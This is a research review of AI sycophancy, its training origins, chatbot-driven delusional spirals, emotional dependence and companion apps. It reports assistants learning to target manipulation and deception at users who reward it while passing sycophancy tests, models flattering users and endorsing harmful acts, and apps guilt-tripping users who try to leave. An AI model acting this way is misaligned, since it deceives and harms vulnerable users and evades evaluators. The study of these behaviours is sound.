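An average can also hide how an assistant treats particular users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed this in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained small assistants on approval and disapproval from users played by other language models. When all the users rewarded harmful validation, the assistant learned to supply it within a few rounds. When only 2% did, the assistant learned to treat those users differently, based on cues in their messages, and behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else.

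The formula for RLHF applies to each prompt separately. If a message suggests that its writer will reward flattery, training can make the model flatter more in response to that kind of message without changing its replies to other messages. Training on contractors' ratings is less prone to this effect because the model usually has no information about who will judge its reply.

Standard sycophancy tests often missed the change. Ordinary safety training improved the assistants' scores on these tests but did little to change their behaviour. Removing problematic conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in others it led to subtler manipulation.

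Williams and colleagues used simulated users that they designed to be exploitable. Their experiment shows what behavior training can pick up, but not how many real people would reward it. It still gives reason to be wary of A/B tests, because a change that affects one user in fifty barely changes the average.

### Sycophancy before preference training

The theory takes the original model's rate of agreement as given. Developers usually build an assistant in stages. Pretraining on large amounts of text comes first, followed by supervised fine-tuning on example conversations and then preference training on judgements of which reply is better. Many researchers have blamed sycophancy on preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this with three small models whose developers have published a version from each stage. They used three tests:

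- **Rebuttals:** how often the model gives up a correct answer when the user argues against it
- **Opinions:** how often it sides with the user's stated view (50% would be neutral)
- **Advice:** how often it validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise

| Test | Model | Pretrained | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
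| Rebuttals | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
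| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. The final models were also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned ones in four of nine comparisons. The largest rise after fine-tuning was 11.7 points, for OLMo 3 on opinions. It came from a last stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which doesn't involve anyone's approval.

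Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern in the models' internal activity that accompanies sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly each training example produced it. Fine-tuning and preference data scored about the same per example, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. This difference in volume is weaker evidence about fine-tuning's role than the test results, because preference training works on the difference between two replies, and the preferred replies scored higher than the rejected ones in all three model families. Frontier models that had already had preference training also wrote a sizeable part of the fine-tuning data, so some of the sycophancy from fine-tuning may come indirectly from training on approval.

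### Why other studies reach different answers

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in one of the same models. The researchers asked OLMo 3 multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, then challenged the answer with short messages such as "Are you sure?" The fine-tuned version gave way 12% of the time and the version after preference training 32%, an increase of 20 points, compared with only 3.3 points on Yang and colleagues' rebuttals. The difference probably comes from the kind of pushback. Yang and colleagues' rebuttals escalated from simple disagreement to arguments and citations, and the fine-tuned model already gave way to 60% of them, which left less room for preference training to raise the rate.

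In both studies, preference training made Tülu 3 slightly less likely to give way to pushback. Their measurements therefore conflict less than their titles suggest, and the effect of preference training depends heavily on the data.

Blank and colleagues traced the increase in OLMo 3 mainly to pairs of replies in which a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred reply and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected one. The large model gave way to pushback 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave way 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed. Yet the replies looked harmless, and the preferred ones agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones did. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious examples did not help. The trained model seems to have learned a general difference between the two Qwen models, including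 the tendency to give way, which hardly appeared in the data.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that researchers have been measuring two behaviours under the name "sycophancy". The first is deferring to a claim that comes with the question, such as "I think the answer is B", and the second is abandoning an answer after the user objects. They tested 13 model versions from five families.

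They also distinguished how far a claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose a pretrained model's log-odds favour the right answer by 1, and a user's claim shifts them by 1.5 towards the wrong one, so the answer changes. After further training, the lead might be 4 and the shift 3. The model now keeps its answer, although the claim shifts its log-odds twice as far. A model that rarely changes its answers may therefore be holding them more firmly rather than weighing claims better.

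Pretrained models already deferred to claims in the question, and deferred more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. When the user only objected, the pretrained models that Yao and colleagues could measure mostly kept their answers. Every later version changed its answer after an objection more often than its pretrained original. In Tülu 3 this behaviour was strongest after fine-tuning and fell with preference training, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

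The largest study, Huang and Cai's *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), complicates this division. It followed 741 model versions from 30 training histories. Huang and Cai wrote the assistant's first verdict on a moral question themselves, so every version had the same answer to defend, and then had the user disagree. In most histories, both deferring and giving way were present before fine-tuning. In OLMo 3, giving way rose sharply late in pretraining, when the developers added data containing instructions. Later training typically raised or lowered the average by about 11 percentage points.

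Huang and Cai tested models on a planted verdict, while Yao and colleagues had models defend their own answers. This difference may explain part of the conflict between their results, since a pretrained model may be less likely to stick to a verdict it would not have given. At one point in pretraining, OLMo 3 abandoned the planted verdict 46% of the time even when the user's next message was neutral. Huang and Cai subtract this rate, but it shows how easily such a model abandons a planted verdict without any pressure from the user.

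Researchers also found that the questions on which a model gives way under pressure depend mostly on its later training. For Tülu 3 8B, they first predicted the final model's weak spots from how a related model answered without pressure. Adding the related model's reactions to pressure removed 85% of the remaining error when it was an earlier version of Tülu, taken after preference training, but 19% when it was a model with the same pretrained base and different later training. Two assistants with the same average score can therefore fail on quite different questions.

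### From open models to products

These studies show that an assistant can be sycophantic before any user has reacted to it, so flattery alone isn't evidence of a feedback loop. They provide much less evidence about how much live feedback adds to sycophancy. In OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, AI models wrote the replies for preference training, and the labels came from an AI judge or from the assumption that the larger model's reply was better. Any effect of preference training on these models' sycophancy therefore did not come from their users' approval. Most of the models studied are also far smaller than the ones behind popular products.

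GPT-4o was already somewhat sycophantic in March 2025, and the earlier stages of training may be largely responsible for that. But sycophancy from pretraining can't easily explain a change between two versions of the same product. The jump in April must have come from something OpenAI changed. The thumbs-up reward is a leading candidate, though not the only one.

A direct test would be to train copies of one assistant, giving users' ratings a different weight in each, and then measure how often each copy endorses false beliefs. Meta's experiment with heart reactions had nearly this design, but its published comparisons covered helpfulness, safety and farewells instead.

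## What agreeable assistants do to users' beliefs

Agreement can build on itself within a single conversation, without any retraining. Suppose a user suspects a colleague of plotting against them, and the assistant replies that the suspicion makes sense. The user becomes more certain and describes more incidents. The assistant bases its next reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier agreement, which makes further agreement more likely.

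### A rational user and a flattering chatbot

Chatbot users who end up convinced of outlandish ideas may seem to have reasoned badly. To see whether good reasoning would protect them, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who applies the rules of probability perfectly. The user wants to know whether vaccines are safe, for example, and starts out at 50%. In the simulation they are safe. Each round has four steps:

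1. The user voices one of the two views, chosen at random in proportion to their confidence. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot draws two relevant facts, much like the day's headlines. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood.
3. With probability π, the chatbot flatters the user by reporting whatever best supports the view they just voiced, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
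4. The user updates their belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

If the user assumes that the chatbot is impartial, the update is

new odds of the falsehood = old odds × P(report, if the falsehood were true) / P(report, if it were not)

A report that supports the falsehood therefore multiplies its odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a report that supports the truth divides them by 1.5. A user who has heard 12 more reports for the falsehood than for the truth is over 99% sure of the falsehood. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral if it happens within 100 rounds.

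The model's settings determine how likely the next report is to support the falsehood. In this table, both flattering chatbots always flatter (π = 1).

| User's confidence in the falsehood | Impartial chatbot | Flatterer that can invent facts | Flatterer limited to true facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| 70% | 40% | 70% | 50% |
| 90% | 40% | 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 40% | 99% | 64% |

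With an impartial chatbot, the user usually learns the truth. The chance of ever getting 12 reports ahead in the wrong direction is (0.4/0.6)¹², or about 0.8%. The flatterer that invents facts only returns the user's own opinion as if it were evidence. After one round, the user is 60% sure of one side. Their average confidence in that side after the next round is

0.6 × 69.2% + 0.4 × 50% = 61.5%

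The lead over 50% has grown from 10 points to 11.5, so the loop gain is about 1.15 at this stage. In the Pólya urn, by contrast, an early lead stays the same size on average. In the simulations with constant flattery, half of the users became convinced of the falsehood, and which users did depended on the opinion they happened to voice first.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each level of π. Even when the chatbot flattered only 10% of the time, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. They also tested a chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of what the user had said. It caused fewer spirals than the flatterer at every level of π, so inventing facts explained only part of the flatterer's effect.

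### Why true statements and warnings don't stop the spiral

A chatbot can flatter a user with true facts alone. When it has two to choose from, at least one supports the falsehood 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). As the last column of the table shows, a user who is less than about 71% confident in the falsehood tends to drift back towards the truth, but above that level each report is more likely than not to make them surer of the falsehood. In the simulations, barring the chatbot from making false statements made spirals less common but did not prevent them.

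Chandra and colleagues then simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be flattering them and estimates π along with the truth of the claim. Such users spiralled much less often, but when π was between 0.1 and 0.5 they still did so significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. At higher values of π the rate fell, because the flattery became easy to detect. Combining the warning with the ban on false statements didn't solve the problem either. A flattering chatbot limited to true facts misled warned users more often than one that made facts up, probably because selective reporting is harder to notice.

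The remaining spirals must be rare, however. If a Bayesian starts at 50% and understands how the chatbot works, probability theory implies that they will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of flattery they considered possible. In the model, the greater danger is therefore to people who reason perfectly but mistake flattery for impartial evidence.

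The paper treats this ideal user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist. Real people could exceed that limit because, unlike the simulated user, they can consult friends, newspapers and other sources. But they may also fail to act on their suspicions. In two widely reported cases, transcripts show that users came to suspect their chatbot of flattery but kept spiralling.

### Experiments on personal conflicts

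Experiments with real people have mostly tested how agreement affects the user. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models affirm what users have done or plan to do. In one Reddit post, someone asked whether it had been all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply, as The Decoder reports, said visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

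On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models affirmed the writer 48% more often than people did. They also affirmed the writer in 51% of 2,000 forum posts where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong, and in 47% of 6,560 statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal acts. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, appears to be the average of these three results, which would make it a difference in percentage points.

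These rates count only replies that clearly took a side. A typical model took a side on 1,432 of the 6,560 statements about harmful acts, so clear endorsements made up only about a tenth of all its replies to them, which is still a lot for acts such as lying and forgery.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined they were the person at fault in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the effect of the agreeable replies compared with the critical ones, in points on a seven-point scale.

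| Outcome | Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone | Imagined dispute, varying its stated source | Live chat about a real conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
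| Intention to return for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one. Making the reply warmer or more machine-like didn't significantly change its effect on participants' judgements. Neither did telling them that it came from a human or an AI, although they trusted the supposed human more.

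The experiments are strong evidence that agreement and criticism have different effects, but they can't show how much of the difference comes from flattery. They had no neutral condition, because people often took neutral replies as approval. Criticism may therefore have lowered participants' confidence as much as agreement raised it. Some participants in the live chats may also have been right about their conflict, which would justify their greater confidence.

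The last row of the table matters when a company chooses between versions of a chatbot by how often users return, but it records only what participants said they would do. The study did not measure whether they came back, or whether their growing confidence made the chatbot agree with them more.

### When disagreement helps

A chatbot can also make people less sure of their views. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports three experiments, the last with 1,183 participants. Agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones made them less extreme and less certain. Slachmuijlder's *Designed to Agree* describes a similar result from Hruschka and Appel, that chatbots could reduce polarisation by challenging users constructively.

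There is also evidence that chatbots can correct false beliefs. In a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, which Cheng and colleagues cite, dialogues with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The same ability to persuade can therefore weaken or strengthen a false belief, depending on what the chatbot argues for.

More disagreement isn't always better, though. Much of what users ask an assistant to confirm is true, and an assistant that disputed it would mislead them too. Lowering everyone's certainty helps users who are wrong but harms those who are right, and researchers who measure only certainty can't distinguish these effects.

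### What users approve of in real conversations

Experiments can't show how often such conversations happen in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude is made by Anthropic, where the study's lead researchers work. A language model rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's picture of reality, replace the user's moral judgement, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions and actions.

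Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. Signs that the user had adopted a false belief, such as ending a relationship because of it, appeared in 0.048%. The second figure is probably an underestimate, since people don't always tell the assistant what they did next. Rates at other companies may differ.

Among conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort reality, the most common cause was flattering confirmation of what the user already believed, and outright invention was rare. Claude's behavior resembled that of the simulated chatbot that flatters with true facts, although Claude often expressed confidence about things it could not know, such as another person's motives. In most groups of these conversations, the distortion grew over the exchange as users looked for confirmation, received it and built on it.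 When users asked for moral verdicts instead, the distortion usually stayed at about the same level.

A self-reinforcing loop would produce escalation, but so would a user whose suspicions were already growing. The study has no comparison with conversations in which Claude held back, so it can't distinguish between the two.

Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of thumbs-up was higher than average for all three kinds of potentially harmful conversation, and for conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users had acted on the assistant's guidance against their own values, and many of these users expressed regret. Users can give a low rating for a mistake they notice, but they have no reason to do so when they have been persuaded of something false.

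Different people rated different conversations, so the ratings don't show that the same user would have rated a more cautious reply lower. The higher approval did hold across all the topics the researchers checked.

The researchers tested whether Anthropic's own training signal also favours such conversations. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out harmful replies, generated up to 32 answers to each, and selected the one that a reward model scored highest. This hardly changed the share of harmful replies. The reward model therefore did not favour such conversations the way users apparently did, but it did not correct the problem either.

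Among the conversations that users rated, potentially harmful ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the riskiest topics. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. The models changed during that time, but the people who gave ratings and what they were willing to disclose may have changed too.

### Delusional spirals

The most alarming reports describe people developing delusions during long conversations with a chatbot. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a psychiatric phenomenon in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. In the paper's account, an isolated or vulnerable person brings a false belief to a chatbot that tends to agree and adapts to its user. The chatbot's confirmation seems to come from a knowledgeable outsider, so the belief grows stronger on both sides. The paper uses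 "belief" loosely for the chatbot, without claiming that it has a mind.

*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) calls the comparison misleading because in the classic cases a psychotic person passes a delusion to someone who is not psychotic, and a chatbot can't be psychotic. It adds that the diagnosis is unknown in most reported cases. According to *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), many of these people already had mental health conditions. Some might have developed a delusion anyway, with the chatbot supplying only the delusion's content, as radio and television did for earlier generations.

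*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examines the conversations of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of whom came from a support group. Most of the messages were exchanged with GPT-4o. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbot attributed great importance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of its messages. All 19 participants treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. One began by using it to write fiction and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character.

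The researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion, so the sample can't show how common delusions are among chatbot users. It also has no comparison group or official diagnoses, so it can't show that chatbots caused the delusions.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used what appear to be the same people's logs to study the order of events. In their statistical model, each delusional message raises the chance of further ones, and the effect fades over later messages. They estimated this influence separately for four paths, in log-odds:

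| Path | Initial strength | Messages until half the effect is gone | Average influence across the logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The user had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. The largest average influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. It averaged 1.09, which corresponds to roughly tripling the odds of another delusional message. If this is right, an assistant that stops agreeing with its user could still prolong a delusion by staying consistent with its earlier messages.

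The model fitted the logs much better when it included the path from chatbot to user. This is evidence against the idea that the chatbot only echoes its user, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot influences the user. A conversation that stays on one delusional subject would produce similar patterns even if neither side influenced the other. The labelling may also have exaggerated the links, because the language model that classified each message also saw the three messages before it. Mehta and colleagues note that a proper experiment would be unethical because it would mean trying to provoke delusions.

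### What memory and long conversations add

If an assistant's earlier replies help sustain a delusion, starting a new conversation should weaken it, but some users work against this. One of the 19 participants had the chatbot write a ritual message to preserve its personality, then pasted the message into one new conversation after another.

*Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three popular memory systems that automatically extract short notes from a user's past conversations and add the relevant ones to new prompts. It concludes that such systems may increase sycophancy. This fits what Jain and colleagues found with memory profiles. They also found that replies took on more of the user's point of view only when the model could correctly infer that view from the context. An assistant that knows more about someone may therefore become better at repeating their own opinions back to them.

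Long conversations can change a model's answers even without stored memory. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* cites an experiment by Geng and colleagues in which models responded quite differently to a moral dilemma after ten rounds of discussion. A single-question safety test can miss such changes.

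## Emotional dependence on chatbots

Long conversations with a chatbot can take time away from other people, which could create a feedback loop driven by feelings instead of beliefs. A lonely person might talk to a chatbot in the evening instead of phoning a friend, see the friend less often, grow lonelier and turn to the chatbot more.

Heavy users of chatbots tend to report worse well-being. This correlation could arise because chatbot use causes loneliness, because loneliness leads people to use chatbots, or because each reinforces the other.

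A single survey can't show whether chatbot use makes people lonely, loneliness leads people to use chatbots, or something else causes both. Repeated surveys of the same people show which change came first, but something else, such as a divorce, may still have caused both. An experiment that randomly assigns people to different amounts of chatbot use can show whether use causes loneliness. To test whether loneliness causes use, researchers would have to change loneliness at random, for instance by giving company to a randomly chosen group of lonely people, and then record how much everyone uses chatbots.

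Chatbot use and loneliness can each increase the other, but too weakly to cause a spiral. Suppose that each extra hour of use a day adds 2 points to someone's loneliness score, and each extra point of loneliness adds 0.1 hours of daily use. The loop gain is the product, 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. If a friend moves away and loneliness rises by 10 points, the person spends another hour a day with the chatbot, which adds 2 points, which leads to another 12 minutes a day, and so on. Loneliness ends up 12.5 points higher instead of 10.

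### The OpenAI and MIT studies

In March 2025, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* presented two linked studies by the company and the MIT Media Lab. In the first, reported in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed more than three million ChatGPT conversations for emotional content and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small group of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, and very heavy users reported more signs of dependence, though both results are correlational.

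*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week randomised trial with 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned people to use text or voice and to discuss different kinds of topic. They first reported that voice and topic made some difference, but in their revised analysis none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

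This last finding is a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot. Those who were getting lonelier may simply have used it more. Everyone in the trial also had a chatbot, so the trial couldn't compare use with no use.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, made that comparison by paying 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants. A group of 306 gave them up for 14 days, and a control group of 319 did so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages from other devices. Productivity was the most frequent use of AI for 84% of participants, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection.

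Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the control group, enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The 14-day group also met people in person more often (+0.18) and felt more supported (+0.10). The effects on mood, general well-being and working time were not significant.

In written answers at the end, 42% of the 14-day group reported little or no change in their social lives. But 19% said they had sought more contact with others, and 8% described turning to people for help or interaction they would otherwise have got from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. Using an assistant can therefore replace contact with other people, even for someone who never uses it for company.

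The experiment has several weaknesses. About 86% of the 14-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the control group, although the estimates were similar after weighting to correct for this. Participants also knew how long they would go without AI, and people who expect a break to do them good may report that it did. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect effects of 0.3 or more, so an estimate of 0.10 is imprecise. Only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week could take part, which probably excluded those who would have found it hardest to stop.

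Two weeks after the experiment, when participants were free to use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. This doesn't show that the benefit grew, because only 442 people answered the follow-up survey and the researchers used a different statistical model for it.

The follow-up also hints at whether loneliness drives AI use, the other half of the loop. If it does, people who had become less lonely should have used AI less afterwards. The 14-day group reported doing so, by 0.43 standard deviations, but the ChatGPT records that 326 participants shared showed no significant difference between the groups. A two-week break might also weaken a habit regardless of loneliness.

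### Short-term relief

Chatbots designed for companionship comfort people in the short run, which gives lonely users a reason to return. For *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues had people talk to a companion chatbot every day for a week. Participants felt less lonely after each session than before it, and on most days they were less lonely than a control group. But loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, possibly because the daily check-ins felt caring.

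This relief may not accumulate over time. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment by Li, Folk and colleagues in which texting a randomly chosen human peer each day reduced loneliness over time, but chatting with a highly supportive chatbot did not. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found no significant overall effect on the social health of its 183 participants after three weeks.

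There is also evidence of lasting benefit. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a study in which users of the companion app Replika were less lonely than a control group after one, three and five months. But these users followed a plan that included regular reports on their emotions, deep conversations and psychological assessments, so people who use such an app as they please may not get the same benefit.

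### Wanting more while liking less

People could return to chatbots for reasons other than relief. Research on dependence distinguishes liking an experience from wanting to repeat it, and people can have one without the other. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether this happens with chatbots that act like friends.

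The researchers made five versions of one model by adding or subtracting a steering vector, a pattern in the model's internal activity that makes its replies warmer and more personal when added, and colder and more formal when subtracted. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones.

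| Outcome | Difference (points out of 100, unless stated) |
| --- | --- |
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging the chatbot was, twentieth session | +4 |
| Helpfulness | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
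| Social health, including loneliness | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

The friendly versions were more appealing at first, but they lost most of this advantage, partly because people came to like the colder ones more. Participants' sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month, and it rose faster with the friendly versions. Most of this rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect the end of the study.

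Kirk and colleagues also found that about 23% of individual participants grew sadder at the end of conversations while liking the chatbot less, a pattern the researchers call a signal of dependency formation. They estimate that one more person shows this pattern for every 23 who talk to a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When people who discuss emotional topics with a relationship-seeking chatbot are compared with people who discuss politics with a relationship-avoiding one, the estimate is one more person for every 11.

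Very friendly chatbots put people off. Attachment peaked at a moderate setting of about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the unaltered model and 1 the friendliest version. Among 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, newer ones tended to be more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model corresponded to a setting of 0.28, below that peak, so a further rise could increase attachment. A company that judged versions by users' first conversations would overrate the friendly ones, because their appeal was strongest then.

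Kirk and colleagues warn of "self-reinforcing cycles of demand". In their randomized experiment, friendly chatbots made people want more AI companionship, which supports the first step of such a cycle. But the experiment fixed how often everyone talked to the chatbot, so it couldn't show that they would use it more. It also found no effect on loneliness, and the loneliness loop depends on such an effect. This result is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' deactivation experiment, which removed all the help that people got from AI assistants, whereas Kirk and colleagues varied only the chatbot's manner in a short daily chat.

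Flattery may affect relationships more than warmth does. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 people in total, one lasting three weeks. After three weeks, people who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. Given a choice of reply styles, most people preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood. If friends come to seem less rewarding than the chatbot, people may see them less, even when they have plenty of time for both.

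### Companion users over a year

A loneliness loop might take years to develop, too long for experiments that last weeks. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025; in *Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters, and collected chat logs from about 240 of them. People with smaller social networks were more likely to use the chatbots for companionship, and people who used them for companionship tended to have lower well-being. Stanford University (2026) says that opening up to chatbots made some people feel worse, but a survey can't establish that, since people may open up to a chatbot because they already feel bad.

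*Living with AI Companions*, by largely the same researchers, followed up with the Character.AI users after about a year and reached 439 of the original 1,182. Heavier users tended to remain heavier users. Someone whose use was one standard deviation more intensive than average at the start was still about 0.43 standard deviations above average at the follow-up, other things being equal. Each additional standard deviation of use at the follow-up went with 0.17 standard deviations less time spent with people in person, and each standard deviation less of that time went with well-being about 0.14 standard deviations lower. Multiplying the two gives an indirect link between heavier use and lower well-being of only about 0.02 standard deviations.

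The order of events is also uncertain. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, together with current chatbot use. Someone who lost touch with friends and then turned to a chatbot would produce the same pattern as someone who neglected friends for a chatbot. The researchers didn't use their main models to test whether unhappy people later used chatbots more, and 63% of the original participants were missing from the follow-up.

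Folk and Dunn tested both directions in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). They surveyed 2,149 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year, according to Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026) and the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. When people increased their social use of chatbots, they later reported feeling more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question.

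On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, Folk and Dunn found that people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a loss of connection. If the feedback loop were strong, both patterns should appear on the same measure. The researchers call their analysis exploratory and advise caution.

### Apps that discourage goodbyes

A companion app can also prolong use by making it awkward to leave. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues collected 1,200 replies to goodbyes, 200 from each of six apps. A language model played the user and, after four exchanges, sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now". Roughly 40% of the replies used one of six manipulative tactics. Some implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, some pressed the user to answer a question, and others ignored the goodbye.

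The researchers then tested these tactics on 3,300 American adults. Manipulative replies raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, mostly because they made people curious or angry, not because people enjoyed them. The same tactics made participants more inclined to give up the app, so a company could lose customers even if the tactics lengthened conversations.

A company that trains on user behaviour could reward such replies without meaning to. Under Chai's label for continued conversation, for example, a plea that draws two more messages from the user would score higher than a polite farewell. It is not known whether this kind of training caused the pleading in any of the six apps. Their developers may have written clinginess into the characters, or the underlying models may have learned it from fiction.

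### Attachment and addiction

Researchers disagree about what to call people's emotional ties to chatbots. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review by Impram, Szabo and colleagues in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. They examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that people form meaningful bonds with them, but that the studies do not establish attachment or addiction.

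Their definitions of attachment and problematic use are strict. In psychology, someone who is attached to a person wants to stay close to them, turns to them in distress, uses them as a secure base from which to explore, and suffers when they are apart. Problematic use means losing control over a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite real harm. Enjoying a chatbot's company or relying on it for reassurance isn't enough to meet either definition. In one of the 12 studies, 90% of student Replika users reported loneliness and 90% felt at least moderate social support from the chatbot, which is as consistent with ordinary companionship as with dependence.

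The review can't rule out that chatbot addiction exists. The records of the original literature search did not survive, the review doesn't claim to have found every relevant study, and two of its 12 studies were preprints. The search also stopped at 2025.

*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes addiction to escapist role-play, to companionship and to endless chains of questions. According to UBC Engineering's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, the researchers compared 334 Reddit posts with six components of behavioural addiction, including conflict and relapse. People described being unable to stop thinking about a chatbot, feeling anxious when they tried to quit, and neglecting work or studies.

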